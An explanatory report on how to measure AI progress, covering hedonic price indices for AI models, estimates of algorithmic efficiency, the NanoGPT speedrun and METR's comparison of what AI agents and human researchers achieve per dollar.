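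Between January 2025 and July 2026, this hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms; 95% interval 10% to 59%). A matched-model index fell by only 7%. New models launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and the prices of older models hardly changed. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

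A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7, far below the five to ten of Gundlach and colleagues, partly because Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, however few people buy it. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell 7-fold a year without weights and 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens it processed. But the period and the standard of performance must also matter. In Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the level.

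The index depends on the accuracy of the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked test questions in the training data would produce this pattern, but other differences between generations of models might too. Removing the six anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. However, under two of Zhu's three ways of handling errors in *θ*, removing them reduced the index's yearly fall by 0.40 and 0.51 in logarithms, roughly half of the original fall each time.

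An index can change a lot even when the ranking of models is stable, because it uses the distances between models as well as their order. With or without the six benchmarks, the average model on sale gained about 1.5 standard deviations of capability over the 18 months. But in the version that takes *θ* at face value, the typical log price premium for one standard deviation dropped from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same gain counted for about half as much. Across all of Zhu's combinations, the central estimate ranges from a 29% to a 59% fall per year.

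### Tokens and finished tasks

Buyers of AI services want finished work, and the price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example in which the price per token rose while the number of tokens fell. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. The cost fell to roughly a third, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled. An index of posted token prices would have risen steeply even though the same score became cheaper to achieve.

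The opposite can happen if new models charge less per token but use many more of them. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that this had happened across the market and that the price per completed task had stopped falling. In November, Zhu withdrew the result. The revised paper has three series for the quality-adjusted price of a task, all ending in July 2026:

| Method | Start of series | Yearly change in log price | 95% interval |
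|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month rolling windows | September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month rolling windows | March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The starting dates differ because a rolling window produces no result until it has filled. Every interval includes both a rise and a fall, and the method changes along with the dates. The results therefore don't establish that tasks got more expensive until early 2026 and then became cheaper, as the central estimates alone might suggest.

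The token counts are an even bigger problem. Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month, so the series does not capture any change in how many tokens a given model uses. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman. Zhu reports that this study found the lowest cost of reaching a given performance on tasks fell about 13-fold each year from 2023. There is thus fairly good evidence that the lowest costs fell steeply, but nobody can tell from Zhu's data whether the average task became cheaper.

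Zhu's revision also lowered the main estimate of how fast per-token prices fell, from 0.73 to 0.51 a year in logarithms. The earlier figure included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live websites instead of archived pages. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the apparent fall in August reflected the change of source.

### From spending to output

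Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used deflators to convert American spending on AI computation into a quantity of output. They estimated spending by calculating how many hours of chip time the electricity used by AI data centres could power, then valuing those hours at rental rates. Spending measured this way rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Physical computation grew faster, at 3.1-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Quality-adjusted output grew almost 24-fold a year.

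Even physical computation is hard to define. Korinek and McKelvey note that counting a chip's arithmetic operations ignores improvements in its memory and in its connections to other chips. Such omissions can matter a lot. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model in each capability band on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and combined the bands in a chained Fisher index. A new band counted only from its second month. The price per token fell 35-fold a year. Answers to benchmark questions also grew 2.2 times longer each year, so they adjusted the fall to 16-fold. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, so inference output grew 39-fold, assuming that providers' profit margins stayed roughly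 the same.

For training and research, Korinek and McKelvey multiplied the growth in physical computation by about 2.8 a year to account for better algorithms, based on a 2024 study of training efficiency by Ho and colleagues. This gave 8.8-fold growth in 2024. Because there is little data on how companies divide their chips between the two uses, they assumed an equal split and averaged the growth rates, 3,798% and 782%, to get 2,290%. A Fisher index of the same two quantities would show about 1,750%, because it gives less weight to the component whose price fell fastest.

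Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) raises the familiar doubt that buyers gain as much as a quality-adjusted figure suggests, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. The problem is greater for research than for AI sales in general, because a laboratory may gain nothing from paying less for answers its models could already give.

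### A constant cannot reveal an acceleration

Korinek and McKelvey's training figure covers experiments as well as the training of finished models, so it is tempting to read it as a measure of research output. They do not present it as a measure of research speed, and it could not work as one. In both 2024 and 2025, their training output equals the growth in computation multiplied by the same 2.8. Whatever happened to algorithms in 2025 could not have affected the result:

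| Improvement in algorithms in 2025 | Growth in computation adjusted for it | Growth recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 2.8-fold, as assumed | 8.9-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 8-fold, twice the assumed pace in logarithms | 25-fold | 8.9-fold |

The recorded growth can't show whether research has sped up, because it already assumes a rate of algorithmic progress. Estimating that rate anew each year would remove the error, but the output series would still be only the estimate multiplied by the growth in chips, so all its information about research speed would come from the estimate.

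Counting quality-adjusted computation as research effort creates another circularity. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a steady rate of progress, while its staff and chips stay the same. If the laboratory counts computation as its only input and adjusts it for this efficiency, measured input triples every year and measured research productivity falls by two-thirds. Some adjustment can be justified, because efficient algorithms let researchers run more trials on the same chips, but the fall in productivity then partly reflects the success of earlier research.

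Prices avoid the first of these problems because they can respond to changes in research. In Bontadini and colleagues' model, the quality-adjusted price of AI falls steadily relative to other goods, at a rate equal to the gap in productivity growth between the sector that makes AI and the sectors that use it. A faster fall would therefore suggest faster progress in making AI. However, this inference cannot separate better algorithms from better chips. It also depends on competition keeping prices in line with costs, so a price war could be mistaken for a research breakthrough.

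### Cheaper AI labour and research productivity

When AI is an input to research, a faster fall in its price makes research look less productive. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million in each of two years, with $80 million going to staff and experiments and $20 million to AI labour. Wages and chip prices do not change, and the laboratory's rate of progress rises by 50%. If each input is weighted by its share of the budget, research effort is multiplied by the growth factor of AI labour raised to the power 0.2.

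| Fall in the price of AI labour | AI labour bought | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | +50% |
| 40%, as in Zhu's index | 1.7 times | 1.11 times | +35% |
| 5-fold, the low end for Gundlach and colleagues | 5 times | 1.38 times | +9% |
| 16-fold, as in Korinek and McKelvey | 16 times | 1.74 times | −14% |

The laboratory's bills and results are the same in every row. Its measured research productivity starts to fall once the price of AI labour drops more than 7.6-fold, which is within the five- to ten-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues report. Measured productivity also depends on how the accounts combine the inputs. If they valued both years' purchases at first-year prices, a 16-fold price fall would quadruple research effort and cut measured productivity by more than 60%.

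A laboratory could therefore appear to be running out of good ideas only because its accountants chose a price index that falls quickly. Conversely, if they chose a matched-model index that missed most of the improvement in AI, they would understate the extra labour AI supplied and attribute the resulting gain to research productivity.

None of these indices was designed to measure a laboratory's costs. They use posted prices, whereas an AI company runs its own models at cost and other large buyers may get discounts. They also price general benchmark performance, or a fixed score that may no longer be high enough for researchers' work. A more suitable index would track the full cost of the same research tasks, such as finding a fault in a training run, and recount the tokens used each time. Zhu recommends monthly token counts because they are needed to convert a price per token into a price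 for completed work.

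## How much computation a given improvement needs

Researchers can count computation in arithmetic operations, so they do not need a price index to compare one year with another. But "compute per gain" can mean either the computation needed to train a model to a set score (training computation per gain) or the computation researchers use in experiments before they find an improvement (research computation per gain).

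Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of computation on trials, most of which fail, and finds a change that halves the computation needed to train a model to a given score, from 100 units to 50. If the next halving takes 3,000 units of trials, finding an improvement of the same proportion will have taken three times as much computation, even though training itself takes less.

### Efficiency as a residual

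*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If reaching a certain score took 100 units of computation last year and takes 25 this year, efficiency has quadrupled. Like the price-based estimate, most figures for algorithmic efficiency include gains from better training data.

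Companies change their methods and their training budgets at the same time, so nobody can read efficiency off a chart of scores. Researchers usually estimate it as a residual. They take the total rise in capability, subtract what the extra computation would have bought anyway, and attribute the rest to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score based on many benchmarks. They assumed that

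score = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations in the training run, *k* is how much extra computation adds to the score, and *b* is the quality of the methods.

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares one set of algorithms and data, so the differences within it should come from computation alone. The average *k* was 0.168. They then found that *b* for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

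A rough calculation shows where the six comes from. The best scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training computation. At 4.5-fold, computation accounts for 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25 of that 0.55, which leaves 0.30 for better methods. Without better methods, the same rise would have required computation to grow 26-fold a year. Dividing 26 by the actual 4.5 gives about six.

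The result is very sensitive to *k*. In the same rough check, the Llama 2 family's *k* of 0.20 gives a 3.5-fold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family's 0.12 gives 22-fold. With a lower *k*, computation explains less of the rise in scores and each remaining point is worth more computation, so the two effects compound. Each family contains only four models, and across the three families Ho and colleagues report estimates ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year.

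### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, from which Korinek and McKelvey took their constant of 2.8. It covers 2012 to 2023 and is now best read as a historical estimate. Ho gives a higher figure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

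| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training computation | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, a personal best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Models that reached each level with the least computation, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (forecast for the following year) |

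Part of the difference is in what counts as training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Gains from reasoning training came mostly after the period the 2024 study covers. Epoch AI tries to include them in its tenfold guess, but companies publish too little about their post-training computation for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

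Estimates also depend on which models are compared. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers reach a level of capability with less computation than anyone had used before. These developers can copy published methods or distil a stronger model, which means training a smaller one on its outputs. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from but took only 3% of the training computation. The gain appears thirtyfold only because the count excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Catch-up progress is relevant to how soon a capability will spread, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leading laboratories make discoveries.

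MIRI's method also has to fit lines through very few models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example from this kind of analysis, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5 to the power 12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Such flukes affect MIRI's median less than its weighted mean. In comments on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author accepts that leaving out proprietary models with unknown training computation is a weakness, but expects it to make the estimate too low.

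Statistical models that use all the data have a different problem. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, but the developers with the largest budgets may also have had the best methods, and the model cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes in the Epoch AI essay that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his study found.

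Some of the agreement between estimates is also weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first is from Ho's 2024 study and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the third comes from the threefold yearly fall in *The Price of Progress*, which is a fall in the price of running finished models, not in the computation needed to train them. The two could easily change at different rates, for example if a company trained a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

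### Gains that grow with the budget

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the changes researchers have made. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Yet Epoch AI points out that their designs are not very different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the source of the unexplained gain.

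The researchers began with a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. They varied one component at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss on text it had not seen. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes combined gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

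Next, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training computation. But a transformer without four main kinds of improvement made since 2017 fell behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

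Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose value depends on scale. Developers once followed the Kaplan scaling rule, which put most of any extra computation into making the model larger. The later Chinchilla rule increases the model and its training text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at small computing budgets but different results at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this difference rather than testing it by experiment, and they assumed that developers followed each rule in turn.

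Extending both trends to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a log scale, the first two make up 88% of the total gain. The overall rate is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho's 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, untested innovations or errors in their own slopes could explain the difference.

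The slopes are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the 2023 run used 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as many. The paper's growth rates imply that the transformer's advantage multiplies by about 2.2 with each tenfold rise in the budget, or 52-fold over five such rises. If the true multiplier were 1.8, the advantage would grow only 19-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than the ones in the experiment.

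If the finding holds even roughly, efficiency estimates can rise without any new discovery. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year. If compute grew tenfold a year, the same design would appear to improve by about 120% a year. A company could then report faster algorithmic progress simply because it was buying chips faster.

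However, scale cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more naturally. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data by pairing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

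Multiplying those factors gives 44, but the measured combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gain from data may also shrink at larger scales. Patel and Han think that small models depend on carefully filtered text because they have little capacity, whereas large models can learn from more and messier text. Gundlach and colleagues, who did not experiment with data, estimate that it contributed at most a threefold gain, based largely on comparisons at 10^20 to 10^22 operations.

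The result also depends on the benchmarks used. In the experiment, training on a collection called the Pile gave worse results than training on the older text used for GPT-2. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, while the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have reversed the ranking.

### Choosing a base

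When gains depend on the computing budget, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms produced a gain of about 20-fold at a budget of 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. The gain at the small budget over this period was less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip.

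The gap resembles the one between a Laspeyres index, which uses the earlier basket of goods, and a Paasche index, which uses the later one. The Laspeyres equivalent measures how much less computation the modest scores of the earlier period need now, which gives roughly the factor of 20. The Paasche equivalent measures how much more computation the 2023 scores would have needed with the old methods, which gives the factor of 3,360. The Paasche figure shows the larger fall because developers moved to large training runs, where transformers save the most computation.

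The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two figures, would be about 260. Averaging works for consumer prices, where the two figures are usually close, but here the result doesn't match the experience of either small or large developers. The Paasche figure also depends on how much computation the older method would have needed, which nobody has observed because nobody trained an LSTM with a 2023 compute budget.

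The measured gain in efficiency depends as much on the method chosen for comparison as on the computation budget. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year. They are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so that advantage doesn't grow. Both rates are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers shows how much a developer who already uses them would gain by switching.

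A chained index that linked the two designs in 2017 would record the transformer's advantage at that year's budgets, about 77-fold, and would never add the growth in that advantage since. This might suit someone who wants to measure discoveries, because the later growth came from larger budgets, but it would not suit someone who wants to know what the discovery is worth today.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

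The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids many of these problems by fixing the target and the hardware. Contributors train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The starting point was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each new record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

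The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold improvement in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year.

This is much faster than progress on the same kind of model over a longer period. METR cites two analyses that start from OpenAI's original GPT-2 in 2019, and in both, the operations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Much of the speedrun's early progress came from applying techniques that were already published. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

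A METR researcher, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, classified every record by where its main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. Of the total 31-fold gain, deeper changes account for a factor of only about 1.5, and changes that the researcher judged shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21. For example, one contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of a transformer that relates different pieces of text to each other. Other records came from hyperparameter changes, faster low-level code or better use of several chips at once.

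The number of seconds an idea saves is a poor guide to how much it matters for other models. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which was later used to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 models. Other ideas may work only on a model this small.

The estimate also depends on whether it measures training time or the number of operations. One of the analyses that METR cites estimates a total speed-up of 707-fold since 2019 on fixed hardware, or about 2.6-fold a year. That is higher than the figure for operations because it includes changes that let a chip do more operations per second, such as less precise number formats. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar 700-fold fall in training time as a simple stand-in for algorithmic efficiency, although they define efficiency in terms of computation.

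Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents made changes such as fusing several computing steps into one and improving how the code used memory. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. METR classed all four records as shallow or moderate, but did not find them very different from recent records by people alone. Four cases are too few to compare the two groups.

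The speedrun's history also leaves out every failed attempt, so it shows how much computation each winning run needed but not how much people and agents used to find it. METR could not learn how many trials the four AI-assisted records took or how much the agents cost to run. The history therefore measures training computation per gain very well but gives almost no information about the research computation or money spent on each gain.

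### What it costs to find the next improvement

Research computation per gain is the computation spent on research in a period divided by the improvement achieved. If the improvement is a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency grows by a factor *a* in a year, then

computation per tripling = research computation in the year × ln 3 / ln *a*.

Suppose a laboratory's research computation grows 3.3-fold a year while efficiency triples every year. Each tripling then takes 3.3 times as much research computation as the last one. The 3.3 figure comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, of how fast the total quantity of AI chips is growing. Nobody has measured the growth of research computation itself. The table starts from 100 units and shows three possibilities for the third year.

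| Year | Research computation | Growth in efficiency | Computation per tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3-fold | 100 |
| 2 | 330 | 3-fold | 330 |
| 3, same pace | 1,089 | 3-fold | 1,089 |
| 3, pace doubles | 1,089 | 9-fold | 545 |
| 3, cost per tripling stays level | 1,089 | 38-fold | 330 |

Even if AI doubled the pace of progress in the third year, each tripling would still take 65% more computation than in the second. Efficiency would have to grow 38-fold in one year to keep the computation per tripling constant. AI's help would therefore slow the rise in computation per tripling but not necessarily reverse it, so someone who looked only for a fall would miss a doubling in the speed of research.

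As with any acceleration, a break in the trend would not prove that AI caused it. AI could even speed up progress while increasing the computation each improvement needs. If agents make experiments easy to set up, a laboratory may run many that it would once have skipped.

The result also depends on whether research computation includes the computation used to run AI agents. Suppose agents help a laboratory find the same improvement with 300 units of experiments instead of 500, but use 200 units themselves. Computation per improvement falls by 40% if the laboratory counts only experiments, but stays the same if it also counts the agents. The agents' computation can no longer be treated as minor. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may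 have been very small at first.

A rise in the computation needed per gain also doesn't necessarily mean that good ideas are running out. If each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the computation in a full training run, and those runs grow 4.5-fold a year, then researchers with 3.3 times as much computation have to run 27% fewer experiments. Each tripling would need more computation but fewer trials. Small experiments use less computation but can give misleading results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the reverse can also happen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it an open question whether experiments must keep growing along with training runs.

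Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency also affects this measure. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, each tripling takes a little under half as much computation. A constant error in the growth rate would change the level of the series but not its trend, whereas joining estimates made in different ways can distort the trend. An analyst who used Ho's threefold rate for the years to 2023 and Epoch AI's tenfold guess for 2026 would find that computation per tripling had halved relative to its trend. Some of that drop could reflect a real acceleration, which Epoch AI considers possible, but it could also result from the newer estimate's broader scope.

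Companies have not published the data that would settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other training outside final runs made up about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, but one year of data can't show a trend. They found no usable figures for how much computation laboratories use to run AI researchers. Estimates of training computation have also become less certain for models released since 2024, so the measure of progress is getting worse as AI agents begin to do more of the research.

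Spending figures are better, but they don't measure research computation directly, because they are in dollars and include the computation that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. If serving customers took a growing share, research computation would grow more slowly than the total. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Repeated efficiency estimates at several fixed training budgets would also help, because they could separate new discoveries from the growing value of old ones.

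### Abilities that no earlier budget could buy

Comparing the computation that old and new methods need to reach a fixed target only works if both can reach it. Patel and Han think that model research from 2019 to 2025 mattered more for making larger training runs possible than for reducing the computation needed to reach a given score. As models grow, training can become unstable or be slowed by communication between chips, and memory can run out. A change that fixes one of these problems may save no computation on a small model that trained well without it.

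For example, suppose an old method works up to 10,000 units of computation and then breaks down, while a new one gives the same results up to that point but keeps working up to a million units. The efficiency gain is zero for every score the old method can reach, but the new method's best models are far better than any the old method could have produced with any amount of computation.

Distillation can have the opposite effect. It greatly reduces the computation needed to match an existing model but does not by itself produce a more capable one. A contest with a fixed target would credit distillation but not the new method in the example, even though only the new method extends what AI systems can do.

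Hicks's reservation price was meant to solve this problem for new consumer goods. The equivalent here would be the training budget at which 2019 methods would have matched today's best models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate a budget of this kind by extrapolating from small LSTMs, which assumes that the old design would have kept improving at budgets 100,000 times larger than any they tested. If a method breaks down or levels off before it reaches the target, no such budget exists, and the efficiency gain has no finite value.

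## What an improvement costs when people or AI agents produce it

A laboratory that wants a better training method can pay for researchers, AI agents, or both, and in each case it also pays for experiments. Cost per gain is the total dollars it spends to get a stated improvement. This measure makes it possible to compare people and agents even though they use very different mixtures of labour, tokens and chips.

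In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR proposed comparing what people and agents achieve at every budget, because a single price would not be enough. An agent may find the first improvement for a tenth of what a person would cost but never find the fifth.

### Two cost curves and the point where they cross

The method needs a problem with a numerical score, such as the time a training run takes, and a starting solution. METR first estimates how much people improve the score at each level of spending. It then has an agent work on the same problem and records the agent's best score as spending rises. In earlier tests, agents improved quickly and then slowed down, while people started slowly but kept improving. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. A laboratory with a smaller budget would get more improvement from the agent, and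 one with a larger budget would get more from people.

A later survey of such measures by METR gives a formal definition. If *A*(*b*) is the score an agent reaches with a budget of *b* dollars and *H*(*b*) is the score people reach with the same budget, then

expenditure horizon = the largest *b* for which *A*(*b*) ≥ *H*(*b*).

METR measures every cost in dollars because a laboratory has to pay for researchers' time, tokens and chip time, which have no common physical unit. Counting tokens alone would make an agent look cheap even if it ran thousands of experiments. The drawback is that the horizon then depends on wages and chip prices as well as on what the agent can do.

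### The trial on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. To estimate the human curve, it interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speed-up, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. Because the model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' figures, METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% speed-up costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

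The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction to the second comes from the interviews. The correction's 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. Individual records varied much more. One took 5 hours and gave a 1.3% improvement, while another took 16 hours and gave 0.3%, so the time per 1% ranged from 4 to 53 hours.

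METR also left out general thinking time. One contributor put his at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Including it would more than double the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. Leaving out the cost of computation matters less, because the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on it, or roughly $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 per record for labour.

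METR then ran six models as agents, once each. The agents started from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used their chips inefficiently because they had constant access to so many.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR checked every solution reported as an improvement by re-running it at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so neither model had a meaningful horizon. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

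A horizon of $3,000 is a modest result. Human labour costs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so at $3,000 the agent and a person would both have made training about 1.2% faster, saving one second. People do better at higher budgets. $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4%, while the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ended at about 1.5%. Contributors had cut training time by 57% in roughly 15 months, so 1.5% equals about eight days of progress at the contest's usual rate.

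Only part of that gain was useful. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the official code, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves useful speed-ups of 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model once its loss came within 0.001 of the goal.

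The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR recalculated the horizon for the two best agents under three assumptions about this cost. Dividing each horizon by its assumed cost gives the speed-up at the crossing point.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speed-up there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
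| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Between the second and third rows, the horizons roughly quadruple but the speed-ups hardly change, because the agents' curves are almost flat by then. The $14,400 is above METR's spending limit for a run, so that figure presumably depends on the curve staying flat. In the first row, people overtake the agents almost immediately, and the two models' ranking reverses. A horizon therefore means little without the human cost behind it.

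Newer models might do better. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run these models on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps and lets contestants change little besides the optimiser and its settings. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5's best run needed 2,726 steps, compared with 3,018 for Opus 4.8.

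Such gains can be expensive, though. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, and one of them lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the experiments would have cost $35,000 for a 2% improvement. But Prime Intellect used idle chips, so its cost may have been much lower.

### Why agents win at small budgets

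Even if an agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't double the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree.

Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let *x* and *y* be the amounts spent on people and on the agent. People find the remaining apples at a rate *h* per dollar, and the agent finds those it can reach at a rate *a*. Then

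share of apples left = *λe*^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*hx*).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples. For each $1,000 spent, people find about 2% of all the remaining apples (*h* = 0.02), while the agent finds about 39% of those within its reach (*a* = 0.5).

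| Budget | Agent alone finds | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| $5,000 | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| $10,000 | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| $20,000 | 20.0% | 33.0% |

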